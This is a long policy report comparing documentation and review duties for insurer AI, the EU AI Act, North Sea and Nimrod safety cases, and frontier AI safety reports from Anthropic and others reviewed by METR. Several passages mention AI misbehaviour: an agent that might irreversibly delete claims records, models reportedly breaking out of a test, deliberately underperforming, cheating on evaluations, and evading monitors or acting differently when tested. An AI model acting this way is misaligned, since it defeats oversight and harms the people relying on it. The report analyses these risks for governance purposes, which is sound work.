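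Trade groups heavily criticised an early draft at the NAIC's meeting in late 2025, but regulators went ahead with the pilot, Hilton reported for InsuranceNewsNet in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Regulators addressed some of the industry's feedback in February, according to Hilton (2026) in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. They also renamed the document, previously called the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", to avoid confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, which notes that the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

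Under the draft, an insurer may offer its existing inventory of AI systems in place of Exhibit A, and may point to answers it has already given to another state. Regulators are to narrow their requests when an examination has a limited scope, and the draft provides for confidentiality as far as each state's law allows. These provisions reduce duplicated paperwork, but they give an insurer no new reason to change a model.

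A revised draft prepared for September treats GLMs as a kind of machine learning and counts them in their own columns, which could affect which model an insurer chooses. If the supplement covered only newer methods, an insurer could avoid questions by keeping its GLM. Counting GLMs too removes that incentive, although a regulator may still ask harder questions about newer methods. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* also reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot.

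In August the pilot's leaders reported progress on the questionnaire and good cooperation between states, but they did not report that any insurer had changed or withdrawn a model. So the main results up to then were clearer definitions and edited forms. The pilot was due to run through September, with company feedback informing later drafts, and regulators were due to consider adopting version 7.0 at their November meeting.

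### Asking for evidence that a control did something

At the same August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described a more demanding test of internal review. In his view, companies whose written policies match may still govern their models very differently day to day. If monitoring shows a model's performance getting worse, he would look for a response, such as a new threshold, a limit on the model's use or more human review. He said a dashboard that never leads to any changes is weak evidence.

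He also wanted companies to give an example of a person challenging a system's result, changing it or stopping the process. When he asks about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, so most of it comes up in conversation, and he said he had not seen much documentation. Some insurers may have better records than they have shown him, but an insurer whose staff had stopped a faulty system would have good reason to tell its rating agency.

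Reviewing a model alone may also miss much of what determines its risk. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted cyberattacks that required many steps. Raising the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text they process, improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise change the risk of an approved model by giving it better tools or wider permissions. To catch this, validators have to review the whole system again when the model's surroundings change.

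Insurers are cautious about agentic AI, which reportedly remains mostly in early pilots, partly because of operational and regulatory concerns. Review may be keeping some of these systems from launch. But Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described a fear that an agent could irreversibly delete a company's claims records to free storage space. An insurer would want to prevent that even if it never had to explain the agent to a regulator.

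Purchased models are harder to review because the vendor controls access to the details. PYMNTS reports that the NAIC is considering a separate framework for outside data and models used in property and casualty pricing and underwriting, which could require vendors to document a model's assumptions, limitations and performance. Insurers would remain responsible for testing what they buy. A vendor that refuses to provide this information might lose customers, in which case the documentation rule would change which models insurers use.

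### The EU makes internal review a condition of launch

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The duties for these systems start in December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

Before launch, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must write technical documentation describing the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the tests and their results, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also cover trade-offs the developers made to comply. A careful provider would therefore record some of the rejected options that US lenders tend to leave out.

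For credit and insurance systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It has to check three things:

1. Its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the AI system does too.
3. The way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring it after launch, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to approve the system first, but authorities can demand the documentation later. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

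The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and it lets people affected by certain decisions ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The design duty applies to the system itself, so a provider can't meet it by rewriting a form. But the Act doesn't require a simple model, and a provider could argue that boosted trees with a good explanation tool qualify.

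The Act may change less for banks than for other companies, because banks can meet most of its quality-management duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them. A bank that already validates its credit models might mainly reorganise its files, while a small software company that sells hiring tools might have to set up a review for the first time. If the Act changes designs, the effect should be easier to find in the software company.

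### Losses, supervisors and explanations

Validation influences model design as well as recording it. Developers know when they choose a design that validators can refuse to approve it, and having to justify complexity gives simpler models an advantage. The banks' testimony about altered variables is consistent with this. So far there is much less reason to think that the supplement and the NAIC bulletin change what gets built, because insurers are mostly asked to describe controls they chose themselves.

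Most of what validators do would make sense even if a bank had no duty to explain its models. A credit model that is overfitted or breaks down in a recession loses money. Validators use Shapley values to find such faults, so an explanation is often only a means of avoiding losses. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as financial, which makes the priority on avoiding losses clearer than it was in the old text.

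The notice duty itself has changed how some lenders build their models. They avoid inputs that combine several facts, to keep their notices simple. A debt-to-income ratio, for example, can be too high because of large debts or a small income, and a notice that reports only the ratio doesn't tell the applicant which. A lender that uses debt and income separately can name the one that counted more. Fear of losses doesn't easily explain this choice, since the combined input might predict default better.

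The duty has also changed how some banks review models. In response to past guidance on topics such as notices, they built automated checks of how accurately their tools explain each model. FinRegLab describes these as checks on the explanation tools, so they affect a model's design only if a bad result leads someone to change the model.

A researcher with access to one bank's files could tell more reliably than from any of this testimony whether the bank simplifies models to meet the notice duty or to avoid losses. A large bank uses one model to approve credit-card applicants and another to forecast losses on the same cards. Errors in either can be expensive, and the same validators may review both, but the bank has to give applicants reasons only for the approval model's refusals. If that model has fewer combined inputs and tighter limits on complexity than the forecasting model, the notice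 duty is a likely cause. If the two models are similar in these respects, the bank was probably protecting itself against losses.

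## Safety cases in offshore oil, aviation and other hazardous industries

The operator of a North Sea oil platform has to convince a regulator, in a written safety case, that the platform is safe enough to run. This is more demanding than a lender's notice duty, which the lender meets by giving accurate reasons for a refusal, even if its model is poor. If an operator accurately describes a dangerous platform, the regulator should reject the safety case. The operator then has to fix the platform or make a bad argument look good. Offshore oil and military aviation offer examples of both, and AI developers have begun to borrow the format.

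### The parts of a safety case

According to *RA1205*, a rule from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, a safety case for an aircraft consists of one or more claims, an explicit argument and a body of evidence. Together they must show that the aircraft is safe "within a clearly defined context". The context matters because an aircraft that is safe on an ordinary patrol may be unsafe when it refuels in mid-air. Most safety arguments also depend on unproven assumptions.

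Suppose an operator has to show that a gas fire is unlikely to reach the living quarters on its platform.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of a gas fire reaching the quarters is about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the operator can't reasonably reduce it further |
| Argument | A fire reaches the quarters only if gas leaks, the gas ignites and the water sprays fail |
| Evidence | Records show one serious leak every 10 years, 1 leak in 20 ignites, and the sprays fail in 1 test out of 50 |
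| Assumption | A fire does not damage the pumps that feed the sprays |

Multiplying 1/10 by 1/20 and 1/50 gives 1 in 10,000. A sceptical reader would first check the assumption that a fire does not cut the power to the pumps. If it does so half the time, the sprays fail in about half of all fires and the yearly risk is about 1 in 400, even though all the evidence is still correct. The operator could change the design by giving the pumps a protected power supply, or it could reword the assumption and hope that nobody questions it.

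British offshore law requires operators to reduce the risk of major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable, even if the estimated risk is already low. If a cheap fire wall would halve the risk in this example, the operator has to build it or explain why not.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Liquid hydrocarbons had leaked from a pump that workers restarted after maintenance, according to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*

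At the time, the Department of Energy enforced detailed rules on offshore equipment and procedures. A company could follow them all without studying what might go wrong on its own platform, and Acheampong and colleagues write that the rules encouraged a "compliance mentality". In 1980 a government committee considered moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, but recommended leaving it with the department.

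Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the disaster. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted the main ones. HSE took over offshore safety. New rules set goals rather than specifying equipment, and each operator had to show in a safety case how it would meet those goals. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, but installations already operating could continue without an accepted case until 30 November 1995.

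### Who reads the case and what they can refuse

HSE's offshore inspectors read each case and decide whether to accept it. Since the transition ended, operating without an accepted case or failing to comply with one has been an offence.

According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), inspectors usually raised a concern informally first. If that didn't settle it, they sent an "issue note". A level 1 note meant that HSE would not accept the safety case until the operator resolved the problem, and a level 2 note meant that it might not. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes.

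HSE accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none, according to Baily (1996), one of its inspectors, in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. This doesn't show that the inspectors were lenient, because many operators won acceptance only after committing to major improvements. The owner of one drilling rig, who had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrading the rig, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. HSE had therefore kept the rig out without refusing its case. A bank's rejection rate is a poor measure of its validators for the same reason.

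### How much the installations changed

HSE listed some of the larger changes that followed its objections. They cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

| HSE's concern | What the owner did or promised |
|---|---|
| A floating platform's moorings could fail catastrophically | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Fire might block the way to a drilling rig's rear lifeboats | Extra heat protection on the escape routes |
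| A drilling rig might be unable to empty flooded pump rooms | More valve controls, some in new positions, and a backup battery |
| A drilling rig's risk calculations had fundamental flaws | Redid the analysis and resubmitted parts of the case |

The first three are clear effects on design, and the objection and response are known for each. HSE counted the fourth as a major change too, although the owner had revised only its analysis.

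Most objections changed only the paperwork. HSE studied operators' responses in a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of issue notes led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to how the company managed safety. Another 45% led the operator to clarify its case, and the other 45% led it to supply more information. If the same rate held for all 588 notes, about 59 of them led to tangible improvements.

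But operators also made changes before HSE objected to anything, because they knew inspectors would probe the case. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one. The companies' spending fits that view. Nineteen companies told researchers from Aberdeen University that they had spent or committed £971 million between 1992 and 1995 because of Cullen's recommendations and the new regulations. About £780 million went on physical work and £135 million on preparing safety cases. The physical work included £202 million for temporary refuges, where workers can shelter from a fire, and £121 million for moving or separating living quarters. The figures for paperwork are probably too low, since many companies left out senior managers' time.

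The researchers estimated that the safety case regulations cost the whole industry £1.2–1.4 billion up to the end of 1995. The operators' association put the cost of all the new offshore rules at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. OPERATORS COMPLETE SAFETY IMPROVEMENTS* (1995).

The duty to write a case did not cause all of this. The same 19 companies had spent £878 million between 1988 and 1992, before the regulations took effect. More than half of that went on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 regulation had specifically required. Ordinary rules can also change equipment, without operators having to write an argument. When the researchers asked 21 companies about their systems for managing safety, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced those systems, and ten others mainly credited Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate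 because some companies acted on the report in expectation of the regulations.

HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk of death before and after the planned work. Expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. On one platform from 1978, a worker's yearly risk would fall from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 1,200. The operators made these estimates themselves and assumed they would finish the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. A year later, Baily wrote that, by the evaluation's estimate, the safety case regime "had" reduced individual risk by about 70%, although the figure was a forecast and the regime was not the only cause of the reduction.

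### Whether leaks fell

An oil or gas leak can start a fire like the one on Piper Alpha, so the number of leaks is a reasonable test of the regime. Acheampong and colleagues analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. The most serious leaks fell faster, from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

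The economists concluded that the decline reflected the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime. Their data support this only weakly. The leak records start in 1992/93, so they don't cover the period before the regulations. When the economists added the oil price to their main model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant. A second model, better suited to such uneven data, put the fall at 5.1% a year with the oil price included, but that estimate wasn't significant either.

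The timing also fits poorly with the idea that safety cases reduced leaks. Leaks per installation stayed within about 8% of their 1995 level until 2004, then dropped and were about 40% lower by 2008. (The estimate for 2011, almost five times the 1995 rate, looks like a data error.) If the cases that HSE accepted by 1995 had caused the decline, it should probably have begun sooner, though operators took years to finish some of the work they had promised. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* reports that HSE had meanwhile set targets for cutting major and significant leaks, and those targets may better explain the later fall.

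Comparing Britain with other countries wouldn't fully isolate the effect of safety cases. In HSE's 1995 evaluation, three large oil companies said they had applied the safety case approach worldwide. They may have spread the effect to the comparison countries, as an insurer might spread the effect of its strictest state's rules by designing one pricing model for that state and using it everywhere.

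### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, most likely because escaping fuel reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

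BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, wrote its safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces these findings). The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case missed the fire risk. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as a form to fill in.

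Thirty years without losing an aircraft to fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year has a 37% chance of such a record even if the true rate is one such loss every 300,000 hours. The Nimrod also changed over those years, so flights in the 1970s could not reveal a danger that engineers introduced in 1989.

Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the faults were present in the design and could have been found.

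In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a military culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He criticised safety cases for their length and obscure language, the routine outsourcing of the work, the lack of input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". The new name would not improve anyone's engineering skills, but setting out an aircraft's risks is a different task from showing that it is safe.

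### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the approach itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and related papers, she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a platform is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may miss a hazard. This seems to have happened with the Nimrod safety case.

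The reader of a safety case can have the same bias. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that a regulator who works through a safety case adopts its author's mindset instead of acting as an adversary. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

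Defenders have answered in several ways:

- **The record in the North Sea.** Wilkinson, who reviewed Leveson's paper on offshore regulation, wrote that published data did not bear out her criticism and that she had given too much space to the Nimrod. He did accept some of her points about the limits of safety cases. But the leak data are too ambiguous to settle the matter for either side.
- **The same engineers elsewhere.** Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a problem. Another message to the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This suggests that safety cases are no worse than civil certification, though both could be biased.
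- **A mistaken premise.** Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, however.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias, which is a stronger claim than most defenders of safety cases would make. If the researchers are right, who reads the case matters more than how hard its author tries to be fair.

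Very little research tests whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues note that the same is true of most safety activities, so it would be unfair to single out safety cases, but this doesn't show that they are worth their cost. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (2014), the largest study of its subject that its authors knew of, concluded that the field needed more empirical studies in industry.

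Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that these methods give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment.

Leveson's main claim would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give several teams of engineers the same design with ten hidden faults, ask half of them to argue that it is safe and the other half to find ways it could kill someone, and count how many of the faults each team reports. A third group could review the first group's arguments to see how many of the missed faults a sceptical reader finds.

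### Why some safety cases changed designs

Lateness alone does not explain the failure of the Nimrod safety case, which covered design decisions up to 36 years old. Most of the early offshore cases were late too. Some of the platforms dated from around 1970, and their owners still spent heavily on altering them. Writing a safety case late mainly makes changes more expensive, as when an operator has to move living quarters that it could have put elsewhere at the design stage.

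By March 1995, HSE had received 13 safety cases for the designs of new installations, some of them too late for its comments to have much influence. This was partly because a safety case can't describe parts that nobody has designed yet, so a detailed one arrives after the main choices have been made. To influence both those choices and the details, HSE would have had to read an outline first and a detailed case later.

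Contractors also worked on both kinds of case. Most offshore operators hired specialists to calculate risks, but many had begun moving this work in-house, partly because their own staff understood the operation and would still be there to answer questions later. Baily warned that consultants left once HSE had accepted a case, and that offshore practice could easily drift from what they had written. Relying on contractors does the most harm when the people who run the system never have to understand the safety case's argument.

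The clearest difference is who read the safety case. HSE did not own the platforms, raised specific objections, and could make operating them illegal. It then inspected each installation under a rolling three-year plan, and used its legal powers at least once to enforce a commitment. On the Nimrod, the ministry's own team helped write the case. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure.

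The offshore operators had also just seen 167 people die on a platform much like their own, so few of them can have assumed that theirs were safe. That shock and a demanding regulator arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects. If the shock caused much of the change, safety cases should prompt fewer changes as the memory fades, even if the rules stay the same.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, some people called for the United States to adopt something closer to the British system, according to Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a published criticism that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them. A government can copy the document requirement in a few pages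 of law, but it would also need inspectors who know enough to find weak assumptions in a safety case and can stop a platform until the operator deals with them.

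## Safety cases and safety reports before the release of frontier AI models

A North Sea operator can't run a platform until the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted its safety case. No US or EU law requires such approval before the release of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time). Developers still write documents arguing that their models are safe enough, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. How much these documents can affect what gets built depends on who reads them, when, and what the reader can do about a bad one.

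### Who reads the documents, and when

| Duty or practice | What the developer provides | When | Main readers | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | The EU's AI Office | Launch needs no approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | The public and state officials | No; the state can seek fines |
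| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | The public and state officials | No; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar documents, plus an annual audit from 2028 | From the start of 2027 | The public, state officials and auditors | Launch needs no approval |
| US voluntary framework | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government | Not under the framework, but it has used other powers |
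| Companies' risk reports | An argument about the risks | When the company chooses | The public and invited reviewers | Only the company can |

The EU's model report comes closest to a safety case. The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties, though companies may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the code must explain in detail in its report why its model's risks are acceptable and how much margin for error it has allowed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the tests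 for themselves. The company can redact the report only if national security law requires it.

The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with the main justification. Similarly, insurers in Illinois can charge new prices before the regulator has read the filing.

However, the Commission has strong powers when it receives a bad report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a company to withdraw a model (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the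 AI Office's first requests for information*). But officials have to notice a problem before they can use these powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

The three US states rely mainly on publication. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time they launch it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report an incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes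 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. An annual audit may come months after a launch, so it can influence the next model more easily than the one the auditor examines.

The federal government has no formal power to approve models, but it has restricted some. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced ones. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.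 The government has not published the details of its framework, so a developer can't know what evidence would prevent such restrictions and has little reason to design a model with the framework in mind.

Readers can challenge much more in some companies' own reports than in others. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). FutureSearch noted that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating AI research as "not reached". That may well be correct, but a sceptic needs the evidence behind it to challenge it.

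One document can serve several of these duties. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, combines material from the EU code and SB 53 in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample written for an imaginary developer. A company could use the sample to find gaps in its safety work, or it could change the names and publish the sample as its own.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

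There are three main arguments that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause harm but won't try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three to address misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The inability argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The argument from safeguards is based on monitoring how staff use the models, restricting computing environments and reviewing the code that models write. To argue that the models can be trusted, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the models' behaviour. It concludes that severe, pervasive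 and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely".

Combining safety arguments as if they were independent can understate the risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is secretly misaligned and a 60% chance that safeguards would stop a misaligned model. Multiplying 2% by the 40% chance that safeguards fail gives a risk of 0.8%. But a model that has hidden its aims from every test may also be good at evading monitors. If safeguards would stop only 10% of such models, the risk is 1.8%, more than twice as high. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, as it considers harm from the misalignment it knows about "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be.

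A safeguards argument can also become false without anyone noticing. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. The company also changed its rating of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. During the gap, an argument that relied on the classifier would have been wrong even if every test of the classifier had been sound.

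Developers can test safeguards more directly than they can test trust, because they can pay people to try to break them. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways around its weapons classifiers as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the comparison could have shown that it had missed the goal.

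Trust is harder to test because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

### From a test score to a claim of inability

An inability argument starts with tests that the model fails. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and how often a model completes them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

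Suppose a developer wants to show that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert 160 hours. The argument might run as follows:

1. The model completes half of the 16-hour tasks in the test.
2. The attack has ten stages of 16 hours each, and the model must complete all of them, so it should succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.
3. The test tasks resemble the attack, and the model did its best on them.
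4. The model will not become much more capable after release.
5. The model is therefore very unlikely to carry out the attack.

Step 2 assumes that a failure at any stage ends the attack. If an attacker can tell which stages failed and retry them, the model needs only about 20 attempts in total to finish all ten stages. The same test score can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on whether attackers can check the model's work.

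The margin is also uncertain, because the attack is ten times as long as the model's estimated horizon but less than three times as long as the top of METR's confidence interval. If new models' horizons double every four months, a tenfold margin lasts about 13 months and a threefold margin about six. A developer that wrote "unable" in January might not be able to write the same about a new model in July.

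Reading a model's reasoning can support step 3. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning on each problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be failing tests on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

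The developer partly controls step 4, since more computing power or better tools can make a model more capable without retraining. When such changes are material, the EU code requires the developer to complete a new report before selling the changed model.

As models improve, they pass the tests that developers once used to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model that passes every test may still lack a dangerous ability, but the developer needs other evidence to show this.

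In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model couldn't automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

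METR also identified a logical gap that no survey about full automation could close. Even a model that can't fully automate research might speed it up a great deal, which could contribute to the same catastrophe.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Some of that evidence emerged only after people had started using the model, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

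### METR's reviews of the August report

Anthropic's next report also described the speed of AI research, and this time METR could compare the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

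The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

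METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold, which is an early warning. The public version of the report was therefore misleading mainly about how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

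The same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress. Most of the team judged that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this partly on a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this estimate subjective.

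News coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded may not carry over to deciding which experiment to run next.

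Readers can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

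Insurers make a similar argument about trade secrets, but a state regulator usually still sees the full filing. METR isn't a regulator and can't order Anthropic to do anything. Publishing the redacted details might also speed up AI development elsewhere, but showing them to a government body under a duty of confidence would avoid most of that harm. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain the full study, by subpoena if necessary.

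METR's independence has differed from one review to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR relied on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days' access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October: the misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact it or veto publication, but did neither |
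| November: the pace of AI research | Internal data and interviews, without access to unreleased models | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The September evaluation is the only one of the three that could have influenced a release, and METR (2026) called it preliminary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described the October review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. So METR had the most information when it was too late to affect the models it was studying. The EU code requires companies to include any available reports from outside evaluators, and a company that used no outside evaluator has to justify that. The code also lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality.

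### What the arguments changed

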